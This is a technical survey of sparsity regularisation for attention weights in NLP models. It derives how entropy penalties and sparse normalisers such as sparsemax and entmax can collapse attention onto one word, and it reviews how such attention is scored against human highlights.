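# Sparsity Regularisation of Attention Weights and Explanation Quality in NLP Models

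## Attention weights, sparsity and two standards for an explanation

Many NLP models contain an attention layer, which assigns a number called an attention weight to each word of a text and then takes a weighted average of the words' internal representations. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they look like percentages of importance. Developers often shade the words of a text by their weights and present the result as the reason for the model's output.

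Sparsity regularisation trains such a model to put most of the attention weight on a few words. The developer adds a penalty to the usual training objective, and the penalty grows as the weight spreads more evenly over the text. Developers hope this will make the explanation shorter and clearer. Researchers disagree on whether it does, partly because they judge explanations by different standards.

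### From a sentence to a prediction

Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative receives the sentence "the plot drags but the two leads are simply wonderful". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each of the ten words is one token. The model then uses a lookup table to assign each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. At this stage, both occurrences of "the" have the same vector.

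An encoder replaces these vectors with new ones that depend on the surrounding words. One common encoder is the bi-LSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). It reads the sentence from left to right, updating a running state at each token, does the same from right to left, and joins the two states at position i into a vector h_i. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, instead recomputes every token's vector several times as a mixture of the others. Both encoders add information from other tokens to each vector, a process called contextualisation. The vector at "wonderful" now contains some information about "leads", and possibly about "drags".

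Next the attention layer compares each h_i with a query vector q and produces an attention score z_i. In the text classifiers that Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained, q is a summary of the whole text, made from the last state of each LSTM pass. Two scoring formulas are common, and Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, experimented with both:

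- additive attention: z_i = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_i + W₂q), where training sets the vector v and the matrices W₁ and W₂
- scaled dot-product attention: z_i = h_iᵀq / √m, where m is the length of the vectors

Scores can be any numbers, so a normaliser has to turn them into weights. The standard one is softmax, α_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Suppose the scores are 4 for "wonderful", 3 for "drags", 2 for "simply", 1 for "but" and 0 for each of the other six tokens. Softmax gives "wonderful" a weight of 0.60, "drags" 0.22, "simply" 0.08, "but" 0.03 and the others about 0.01 each. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero for finite scores, but other normalisers, such as sparsemax, can.

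The layer then computes the weighted average c = Σ α_i h_i, and a small network turns c into a probability that the review is positive. That network receives no other input from the sentence, so the weights look like an explanation of the decision.

The method changes slightly for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nguyen and colleagues use the summary of each sentence as the query over the tokens of the other, so every pair of sentences yields two sets of weights, and the classifier receives both averages joined together. Transformers have many attention heads in many layers, each with its own weights, so there is no single set to show a reader.

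### Measuring how far the weight spreads

The usual measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ α_i ln α_i, where zero weights contribute nothing. Its exponential, exp(H), called the effective number of tokens, is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

| Weights over ten tokens | H | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.1 each | 2.30 | 10 |
| The film-review example | 1.25 | 3.5 |
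| All weight on one token | 0 | 1 |

The largest possible entropy for a text of n tokens is ln n, so long texts can reach higher values than short ones. Meister and colleagues therefore divide H by ln n, and Nguyen and colleagues get the same effect by taking logarithms to base n. The example sentence scores 0.54 on this normalised scale. In training, Nguyen and colleagues also add the normalised entropy, multiplied by a penalty strength λ, to the classification loss.

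Entropy does not depend on which words hold the weight. Putting all the weight on "the" gives the same entropy as putting it all on "wonderful". An entropy penalty therefore pushes the model to concentrate weight on a few words, but we need a separate standard to judge whether those words are a good selection.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

There are at least two standards for an explanation, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) asks researchers not to confuse them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

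An explanation can easily be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns to justify a model's decisions by imitating explanations written by people. For the film review, it might write that the acting makes up for a slow plot. A reader would accept that, but nothing guarantees that the classifier computed anything of the kind. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) recounts an earlier finding that illustrates the opposite case. A classifier separated documents on Christianity from documents on atheism with 94% accuracy, using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". A faithful explanation would highlight those words. Most readers would find it absurd, but only a faithful explanation would reveal that the model was broken.

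The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here.

They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's computation.

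Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary across models, tasks and inputs, because every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. Their distinction still underlies the evaluation in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), which also points to experimental evidence that coherent explanations can misrepresent a model's decision process.

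### Texts with human highlights

Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with human highlights, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Three English datasets are often used for this.

e-SNLI consists of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which annotators marked the words that make the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither. The instructions shaped the result. Camburu and colleagues required at least one marked word in each sentence for contradictions, allowed marks only in the second sentence for neutral pairs, and encouraged annotators to pass over wording that both sentences share. Nguyen and colleagues find some of the highlights unconvincing for that last reason.

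*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, with three annotators per post. Annotators highlighted words in the posts that the majority judged hateful or offensive, but did not need to do so for posts labelled "normal". The highlights cover about 5.5 tokens per highlighted post on average, while the average post in the whole dataset has 23 tokens.

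Yelp-HAT is a set of restaurant reviews in which people marked the parts that justified their label. Nguyen and colleagues used a version with 3,482 reviews.

None of these is a fully reliable reference. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports that agreement among HateXplain annotators on which words to mark is only 0.49, where 1 is full agreement. The labels are also questionable. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed the 597 test posts on which a model and the dataset disagreed and judged 335 of them problematic. Highlight length also matters for sparsity, because if people typically mark five or six words, a model in single-word collapse, with nearly all its attention on one token, will miss most of what they marked even when that token is a good choice.

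### The dispute of 2019

Before 2019 researchers often assumed that high attention weights identify the words responsible for an output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on classification, question answering and inference, mainly with bi-LSTM encoders. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of feature importance, and that different weights should lead to a different output. The measures they used were gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each token, and leave-one-out, the change in output after deleting a token. The rank correlation between attention and gradients (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order) averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset and class, and the correlation with leave-one-out averaged between 0.05 and 0.44. They then kept the trained model fixed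 and replaced only the weights. In one negative film review the original weights were highest on "waste" and a substitute set was highest on "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights did change the output in some cases, notably for hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words largely determine the decision. Jain and Wallace also conceded that gradients are not ground truth and that irrelevant words may lower the correlation.

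Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but thought the replacement test far too weak to rule out attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained component that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. An average review in their film data has 179 tokens, so such a search will almost always find another combination that gives the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false; attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". In their own tests, fixing all weights to be equal barely lowered the F1 score on news topics (from 0.964 to 0.960), so those datasets can't be used to test claims about attention. On film reviews, they passed the bi-LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word in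 isolation, and it scored 0.905, against 0.863 with equal weights. But they also trained complete models that matched the original outputs with quite different attention. Those weights worked poorly in the simple network, which scored 0.700 on film reviews, but Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their existence was reason enough for caution for anyone seeking the one faithful account of a model from its attention. They thought this didn't affect work that aims only at plausible explanations.

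Much of the dispute was therefore about which standard applies, and later work has not settled the rest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use methods built for that purpose, such as gradients, rather than attention. By 2022 the follow-up literature was large enough for Bibal, Cardon and colleagues to write an introduction to the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022). According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side had definitive theoretical support. Naim and Asher (2024) went further in *On explaining with attention matrices*, arguing that the formal case against attention is mistaken, at least once you isolate the part of the attention matrix that affects the output.

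The most recent evidence tends to support the sceptics. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention weight that small language models place on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. This had no effect on the behaviour of two models, a mixed effect on a third and signs of harm in a fourth. However, they confirmed the increase only at short distances, whereas they found the lack of effect on behaviour at longer ones.

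### Why sparsity looked like a remedy

Some of the trouble seemed to come from the weights being so diffuse. If 179 tokens each have a little weight, shading a review by weight leaves most of it a similar grey. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low plausibility of weights over LSTM encoders to this spreading. In *Interpretable Structure Induction via Sparse Attention*, Peters, Niculae and Martins (2018) made a related complaint about neural networks in general. They argued that it is hard to work out what triggered a prediction when everything depends a little on everything else, and proposed sparse attention as a promising solution.

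Short explanations are also easier to use. In their survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) define a rationale as a condensed version of the input that a person can readily understand and that leads the model to the same prediction as the full text. Brevity does not guarantee the same prediction. Even Jain and Wallace saw promise in attention that selects a modest subset of the inputs, because the selected inputs would then be responsible for the output by construction.

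That last step holds if the model can use only the selected words, but it may not hold for an attention layer on top of an encoder. In the average c = Σ α_i h_i, the weight α_i multiplies the vector h_i, whereas the shaded text shows α_i on word i. The shading is right only if a weight on a token's internal vector amounts to a weight on the word itself, and Meister and colleagues objected that advocates of sparse attention had assumed this without good evidence.

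One of their observations shows that the assumption can fail badly. A model with no attention, which passes only the encoder's last vector to the next stage, is equivalent to a model with attention weights of 0, 0, …, 0, 1. These weights have an entropy of zero and an effective number of tokens of 1, so they are as sparse as possible by either measure. In the film review, only "wonderful" would be shaded. But a left-to-right LSTM has already processed the nine words before "wonderful", so its state there summarises the whole sentence. Deleting "drags" could still change the prediction, even though its weight is zero.

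## Theory: how attention is made sparse and why it can end on one word

A developer can make attention sparser by adding a penalty to the training loss or by replacing softmax with a normaliser that gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero. Either method can leave all the weight on one word. A penalty can do this because it keeps pushing the weights towards that outcome, and a sparse normaliser does it whenever one token's score exceeds the others by a large enough margin.

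### Adding entropy to the loss

The usual regularised loss is

L = L_task + λH(α)

Here L_task is the ordinary loss for the task and λ is again the penalty strength. Training lowers L by gradient descent, which computes how L changes with each of the model's parameters and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces L. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot trained a bi-LSTM model for natural language inference with this loss in *Filtrage et régularisation pour améliorer la plausibilité des poids d’attention* (2022). Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy used the same penalty on images in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022).

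Values of λ from different papers are not always comparable. The 2022 inference model penalised the entropy H, whereas the 2025 models of Nguyen and colleagues penalised the normalised entropy, H / ln n. For a sentence of 20 tokens, ln n is about 3, so a λ of 0.03 in the later paper penalises entropy about as strongly as 0.01 in the earlier one.

An L1 penalty, the sum of the numbers' absolute values, is the standard way to get sparsity in machine learning, but it can't replace entropy here. Attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so their L1 penalty is always 1, and adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its gradient. *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li and Rangapuram, 2016) describes this failure for any non-negative numbers with a fixed sum. The same problem arises in *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* (2026) with the weights that combine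 the predictions of many models. An L1 penalty on the scores would push attention towards equal weights, because it would shrink all the scores towards zero and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights.

Li and Rangapuram also showed that no convex penalty can promote sparsity under this constraint. A function is convex if its value at the average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. If a penalty treats all tokens alike, reordering a set of weights doesn't change the penalty, and the average of all the reorderings is the uniform distribution. A convex penalty of this kind is therefore at least as low for uniform attention as for any other, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

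Entropy is concave, and it is lowest when one token has all the weight. The same is true of −Σα_i², the negative sum of squared weights, which both of those papers use in some form. A penalty needs this shape to produce any sparsity, and the same shape allows attention to collapse onto a single word.

Even with such a penalty, softmax never produces an exact zero. Suppose a text has ten tokens and nine of them share the same score. The tenth token's score must exceed theirs by about 6.8 for its weight to reach 0.99, and by about 9.1 for it to reach 0.999. The entropy keeps falling as this gap grows, so the penalty keeps pushing the scores apart. Developers who need exact zeros often set weights below some threshold to zero.

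### Earlier penalties

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, introduced an early penalty that concentrates attention, although their main concern was redundancy. Their model computes several sets of attention weights for each sentence, so that each set can pick out a different part of it. These sets form the rows of a matrix A, and the penalty is

P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²_F

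The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of AAᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The off-diagonal entries of AAᵀ measure how much two rows of A overlap, and the penalty pushes them towards 0. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights in one row, and the penalty pushes it towards 1, which it can reach only if a single token has all of that row's weight.

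P is therefore zero only when each row sits on one word and no two rows share a word. Each row has then collapsed to a single word, but a reader would still see r different words from a model with r rows. Lin and colleagues first considered separating the rows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. They found that this made training unstable and did not make each row more focused.

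*Attention with Sparsity Regularization for Neural Machine Translation and Summarization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applied sparsity regularisation to attention in both tasks. Pandey and colleagues cite it as an example of using sparsity mainly to increase accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues cited it in 2022 when they chose an entropy penalty to improve plausibility.

### How the penalty changes each score

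Softmax computes the attention weights from the scores, so training can change the weights only by changing the scores. The effect of the entropy penalty therefore depends on the gradient of the entropy with respect to each score z_i.

1. Changing a single weight α_j changes the entropy at the rate ∂H/∂α_j = −(ln α_j + 1).
2. Changing the score z_i changes every weight, since they have to keep summing to 1. For softmax the rate is ∂α_j/∂z_i = α_j(δ_ij − α_i), where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.
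3. Multiplying these two rates and summing over all tokens j gives ∂H/∂z_i = −α_i(ln α_i + 1) + α_i Σ_j α_j(ln α_j + 1). The last sum equals 1 − H, so the ones cancel.

The result is

∂H/∂z_i = −α_i(ln α_i + H)

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) applies an equivalent formula to the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its labels, but with the opposite sign. This rewards high entropy to make the classifier less overconfident.

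Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so the penalty alone changes z_i in proportion to λα_i(ln α_i + H). This raises the score when α_i is greater than exp(−H) and lowers it when α_i is smaller. The threshold exp(−H) is 1 divided by the effective number of tokens, which is the weight each token would have if attention were shared equally among that many tokens.

Suppose five tokens have the weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Their entropy is about 1.39 and the threshold is about 0.25, so the scores of the first two tokens rise and the other three fall. If the weights are more concentrated, at 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is about 1.00 and the threshold rises to about 0.37. The second token still has a weight of 0.30, but its score now falls. The table gives the push on each score, α_i(ln α_i + H), before multiplication by λ.

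| Token | Weight | Push on score | Weight when more concentrated | Push on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.190 | 0.60 | +0.294 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.057 | 0.30 | −0.061 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.076 | 0.05 | −0.100 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.091 | 0.03 | −0.075 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.080 | 0.02 | −0.058 |

Under softmax, a token gains weight only if its score rises faster than the weighted average of all the scores. In the less concentrated state, that average is rising at 0.069, so the second token is already losing a little weight even though its score is rising at 0.057.

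### Why only one-word states are stable

The push on every score is zero only if each token with any weight has a weight of exactly exp(−H), which means those tokens share the weight equally. With two tokens at 0.5 each, the penalty has no effect. If the weights shift slightly to 0.51 and 0.49, the first score gets a push of +0.010 and the second a push of −0.010, and the difference grows. Ties among three or more tokens break in the same way. When one token has all the weight, a small shift of weight to another token produces a push that reverses the shift, so these are the only stable states under the penalty alone.

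The formula also implies that, barring an exact tie, the penalty alone ends with attention on whichever token had the largest weight at the start. The threshold exp(−H) is a geometric mean of the weights, with each weight counted in proportion to itself, so the largest weight is never below it. The penalty therefore never pushes that token's score down. Above the threshold, the upward push increases with the weight, so no other token's score rises faster.

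That token may be a poor choice. Early in training, it may have the largest weight more because of the random initial parameter values than because of its relevance to the task. Only the task loss can correct this, since entropy is the same whichever token has the largest weight.

Using a different penalty doesn't avoid the problem. For −Σα_i², the same derivation gives a threshold of Σα_i², which is 0.285 for the first set of weights above and 0.454 for the second, so the same tokens gain and lose weight as under the entropy penalty. Citing earlier work, Nguyen and colleagues describe the differences between sparsity penalties as marginal, both for training speed and for the resulting explanation.

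An experiment by Pandey and colleagues fits this account. They made mosaics of nine small images, eight of background and one of a car, a plane or a bird. The model had to name the class of that one image, and was trained without being given its position. They then measured how often that image received the highest attention score. With ordinary softmax, it did so in 79.8% of the test mosaics. The entropy penalty concentrated attention more, reducing average entropy from 1.03 to 0.81, but the share stayed almost the same, at 80.0%.

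Sparsemax raised the share to 91.4% in the same experiment, but only when the model averaged the images themselves. When it averaged vectors from a hidden layer, which is closer to how attention works in text models, softmax reached 86.2%, the entropy penalty 83.6% and sparsemax 85.5%. On a second dataset, made of artificial two-dimensional points, the entropy penalty and sparsemax both stayed within about one percentage point of softmax. These are toy tasks in which one segment settles the answer, so they are weak evidence about texts where several words matter together. But a similar failure occurs in text. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues found that a strong penalty had left one sentence's attention on the word "with".

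### How the task loss resists

In real training the task loss can oppose the penalty. If a classifier needs both "drags" and "wonderful" to label the film review correctly, moving all the weight to "wonderful" will increase its errors, and the gradient of the task loss will move some weight back to "drags".

The contest is easiest to follow with two tokens. Let token 1 be the leader and let Δ = z₁ − z₂ be its lead in score. Let D be the rate at which the task loss would fall if weight moved from token 1 to token 2. Combining the two gradients, the push on the lead is

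2α₁α₂(λΔ − D)

The lead shrinks if λΔ is smaller than D and grows if λΔ is larger, so the tipping point is Δ = D/λ. Suppose D is 0.05. With λ = 0.01, the tipping point is a lead of 5, or weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the penalty outweighs D only when the model is already close to collapse. With λ = 0.05, it is a lead of 1, or weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which is quite an ordinary split.

For any λ above zero, some lead is large enough to pass the tipping point, so the one-word state is always stable once the model gets close enough to it. A small λ only makes the model unlikely to get that close. A modest increase in λ can move the tipping point into the range of weights that the model normally produces, which would explain why collapse can be sudden. The 2022 inference model collapsed in this way, with an average entropy close to zero at λ = 0.01.

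D is not constant. It often grows as the useful token loses weight, because the model then makes larger errors. If it grows fast enough, the two pushes balance at a stable split of attention weight between the tokens, which is what a developer hopes for when adding the penalty.

The encoder can weaken this resistance through contextualisation, though. Further training could make the vector at "wonderful" carry more of the information about "drags" that the classifier uses. Moving weight back to "drags" would then reduce the task loss less, so D would shrink and the tipping point would come closer. The model could end up accurate even with its attention collapsed onto one word.

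### Why recovery is slow

The factor α₁α₂ in the formula scales the push. It is 0.25 when the two weights are equal and about 0.001 when they are 0.999 and 0.001. For the same value of λΔ − D, the push is therefore about 250 times weaker at the unequal weights, even if the task loss strongly favours the second token.

Softmax itself makes a collapse onto one word hard to undo. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) gives the Jacobian of softmax, the table of its rates of change, as Diag(α) − ααᵀ, where Diag(α) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, every entry in this table is zero. The task loss can affect the scores only through the Jacobian, so a collapsed text sends almost no signal back to them, even when the model gets its label wrong. Setting λ back to zero would remove the penalty but would not strengthen this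 signal.

The analysis so far assumes that each score can move separately, which isn't true in a real model. Additive attention computes every token's score in every text from the same vector v and matrices W₁ and W₂, so a training step that raises the score of "wonderful" in one review will also change scores in thousands of others. Training on other texts may therefore cause a collapsed text to recover, or a text with well-spread attention to collapse.

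The 2022 inference model used Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak gradient does not always mean a small step. The derivation therefore indicates which way the penalty pushes and where the gradient weakens, but it cannot predict the value of λ at which a particular model will collapse, or on which word.

### Sparsemax

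Martins and Astudillo proposed sparsemax as a replacement for softmax that can give exact zeros without any penalty. Its definition is

sparsemax(z) = argmin_p ‖p − z‖²

where p ranges over all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. In other words, sparsemax returns the valid set of weights that lies closest to the scores. The set of all valid weights is called the probability simplex. For three tokens it is a triangle, with a one-word state at each corner, and finding the closest point on it is called projection.

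For three tokens with scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold τ from every score, replaces any negative result with zero, and chooses τ so that the weights sum to 1. If all three tokens kept some weight, τ would have to be 0.3, but this would give the third token a weight of −0.2. Sparsemax therefore drops the third token. With two tokens left, τ is (1.0 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

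By the same reasoning, if only the top-scoring token has weight, τ must equal its score minus 1. Every other token stays at zero as long as its score is no higher than τ. Sparsemax therefore puts all the weight on one token exactly when that token's score is at least 1 higher than the next highest. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* that sparsemax gives the weights 0 and 1 both for the scores 0 and 1 and for the scores 100 and 101. They consider this a flaw, since 100 and 101 are nearly equal in relative terms.

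In natural language inference, Martins and Astudillo found that sparsemax performed about as well as softmax while attending to fewer words.

### Entmax and sparsegen

Sparsemax has no setting for how sparse the weights should be. Two later normalisers add one.

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) starts from the fact that softmax and sparsemax both choose the weights p that maximise the average score plus an entropy term, pᵀz + H(p). Softmax uses the Shannon entropy, and sparsemax uses the Gini entropy, ½Σp_i(1 − p_i). This objective rewards entropy, whereas the regularised loss penalises it.

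Their normaliser, α-entmax, uses a family of entropies that includes both. The plain α in its name is a number that the developer sets, unlike the attention weights α_i. For α above 1 the entropy is

H_α(p) = Σ(p_i − p_i^α) / (α(α − 1))

and the solution is

p_i = [(α − 1)z_i − τ]₊^(1/(α−1))

where [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and τ again makes the weights sum to 1. A computer can find τ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and Peters and colleagues also found a faster exact method for α = 1.5.

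α-entmax gives one token all the weight when its score leads the next-highest score by at least 1/(α − 1). This follows from the formula, because the leading token has a weight of 1 when (α − 1)z₁ − τ = 1, and the next token has a weight of zero when (α − 1)z₂ ≤ τ. The required lead is 10 for α = 1.1, 2 for α = 1.5 and 1 for α = 2, where entmax is the same as sparsemax. As α approaches 1, the required lead grows to infinity and entmax becomes softmax. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) notes that an infinite α always selects the highest-scoring token.

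How much accuracy a model loses with sparse attention seems to depend on the rest of the model. Peters and colleagues trained models to inflect words, such as turning "draw" into "drawn". With larger training sets and a softmax output layer, accuracy fell from 93.2% with softmax attention to 91.0% with sparsemax attention. With the same training sets and a 1.5-entmax output layer, it fell from 94.4% to 94.1%. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) brought entmax attention to transformers, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses the same definition for long texts. Other designs learn α during training or favour groups of neighbouring words.

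Sparsegen, from Laha and colleagues, keeps the projection of sparsemax and adds the negative squared term that also appears among the penalties:

sparsegen(z) = argmin_p ‖p − z‖² − λ‖p‖²

This λ is a setting of the normaliser and must be less than 1. It is unrelated to the penalty strength λ in the regularised loss, and a model could use both. The general version of sparsegen first applies a function g to each score, which the formula above omits. Expanding the squares shows that sparsegen(z) equals sparsemax(z/(1 − λ)), so a positive λ scales the scores up before projection and a negative λ scales them down. All the weight goes to one token when its score leads by at least 1 − λ, and Laha and colleagues mark these boundaries in a diagram of the two-token case. A higher λ therefore makes attention sparser. One sentence in their paper reverses the two extremes, but the formula and the rest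 of the paper support this reading.

The scores from the film review (4 for "wonderful", 3 for "drags", 2 for "simply" and less for the rest) show how much the normaliser matters.

| Normaliser | Lead that gives one token everything | "wonderful" | "drags" | "simply" | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no finite lead | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 3.5 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −3 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
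| Sparsegen, λ = −1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1.5-entmax | 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score for "wonderful" is exactly 1 higher than the score for "drags", so sparsemax gives "drags" zero weight, while softmax gives it more than a fifth of the weight. A reader looking at the sparsemax weights would see only the positive half of a mixed review. This comparison uses the same scores for both methods, but a model trained with sparsemax from the start would probably learn different scores.

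### What happens to a token with zero weight

Sparse normalisers also change how easily a token can regain weight. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and the score of the second rises slightly. According to the Jacobian that Peters and colleagues derived, its weight grows at a rate of about 0.01 per unit of score under softmax, 0.09 under 1.5-entmax and 0.5 under sparsemax. Under sparsemax the rate depends only on how many tokens have nonzero weight, so, as Peters and colleagues note, it is the same at (0.99, 0.01, 0) as at (0.5, 0.5, 0).

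A token that still has a little weight can therefore recover much faster under sparsemax than under softmax. But once its weight reaches zero, a small change in its score has no effect unless the score is right at the threshold. When one word has all the weight and its score leads the next highest by more than 1, the whole Jacobian is exactly zero, whereas under softmax it is only very small. The text then contributes no gradient to its own attention scores, and its attention can spread again only if other texts change the shared parameters or the encoder's vectors change.

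This makes the one-word state harder to leave under sparsemax than under softmax, but sparsemax does not keep pushing the model towards it. Without an entropy penalty, only the task loss or a change in the shared parameters can raise a score's lead above 1. If the task needs two words, the task loss can hold the lead below 1 indefinitely, whereas an entropy penalty would keep pushing it up.

A setting such as α = 1.5 or λ = 0.5 also does not fix the degree of sparsity. It determines how far one score must lead the others to take all the weight, but training determines the scale of the scores, so the model can learn larger or smaller leads. In additive attention, for example, halving the vector v halves every score. A model using sparsegen with λ = 0.5 could halve v and get exactly the weights that sparsemax gave before. Some recent circuit experiments avoid this problem by using gates to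 switch individual connections between token positions on or off, and penalising the number that stay on.

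## Comparisons with words that people highlighted

An entropy penalty concentrates attention on whichever word already has the most weight, so we cannot predict from theory whether a person would have chosen that word too. Researchers test this by training the same model several times with different penalty strengths and comparing each version's attention weights with human highlights on texts not used in training. Two studies by Nguyen and colleagues did this with bi-LSTM models. In both, a mild penalty brought the weights closer to the highlights, while a somewhat stronger one led to attention collapsing onto a single word.

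### How to score weights against highlights

A highlight is a yes-or-no mark, while an attention weight is a number between 0 and 1. To compare them, a researcher can pick a threshold and treat every word with a weight above it as selected. Recall is the share of highlighted words that are selected, and precision is the share of selected words that are highlighted. The false positive rate is the share of unhighlighted words that are selected.

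All three depend on the threshold, so researchers usually sweep it from high to low and summarise the resulting curve in one number:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate. As Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, explain, it measures how likely a randomly chosen highlighted word is to rank above a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. Ties count as half.
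- AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the area under a plot of precision against recall. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of this kind, adopted it for methods that give every token a score.

A perfect ordering scores 1 on both AUROC and AUPRC. Equal weights score 0.5 on AUROC, but on AUPRC they score the share of words that are highlighted, about 0.18 in e-SNLI. AUPRC values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. A person would not score 1 either, because people disagree about which words to highlight. In e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority of three and found an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.80.

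Both measures penalise very sparse attention. Suppose annotators highlighted 3 of the 12 words in a sentence, which makes 27 pairs of a highlighted and an unhighlighted word. If one highlighted word has all the weight, it ranks higher in its 9 pairs and the other 18 pairs tie. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (9 + 9)/27 = 0.67. If an unhighlighted word has all the weight, it ranks above the 3 highlighted words and the other 24 pairs tie, so AUROC is 12/27 = 0.44.

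| Weights over the 12 words | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 highlighted words ahead of the rest | 1 | 1 |
| All weight on one highlighted word | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All weight on one unhighlighted word | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The AUPRC column uses a stepwise calculation. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines instead would give 0.75 for the single highlighted word and 0.13 for the single unhighlighted one, so AUPRC is unreliable when many weights are tied.

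A model that always picked one highlighted word and ignored the rest would thus score 0.67 on such sentences, although a reader might be happy with one well-chosen word. This ceiling applies only when the remaining weights are exactly equal, as they are when sparsemax sets them to zero. Softmax leaves tiny weights that still differ, so a word with a weight of 0.00001 ranks above one with 0.000001, even though no reader could see the difference in shading.

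AUROC within a text depends only on how the attention weights rank the words, so concentrating the weights without changing the ranking cannot raise it. For example, doubling every attention score before the softmax makes the weights much more concentrated but leaves the words in the same order. If a sparsity penalty improves AUROC, training must have moved highlighted words up the ranking.

AUROC and AUPRC differ in how much they penalise a mistake at the top of the ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived formulas that make this clear. Let t be the weight of a randomly chosen highlighted word, F(t) the false positive rate at that threshold, S(t) the share of all words above it, and u the share of words without a highlight. Averaging over t gives

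AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − u · E[F(t)/S(t)]

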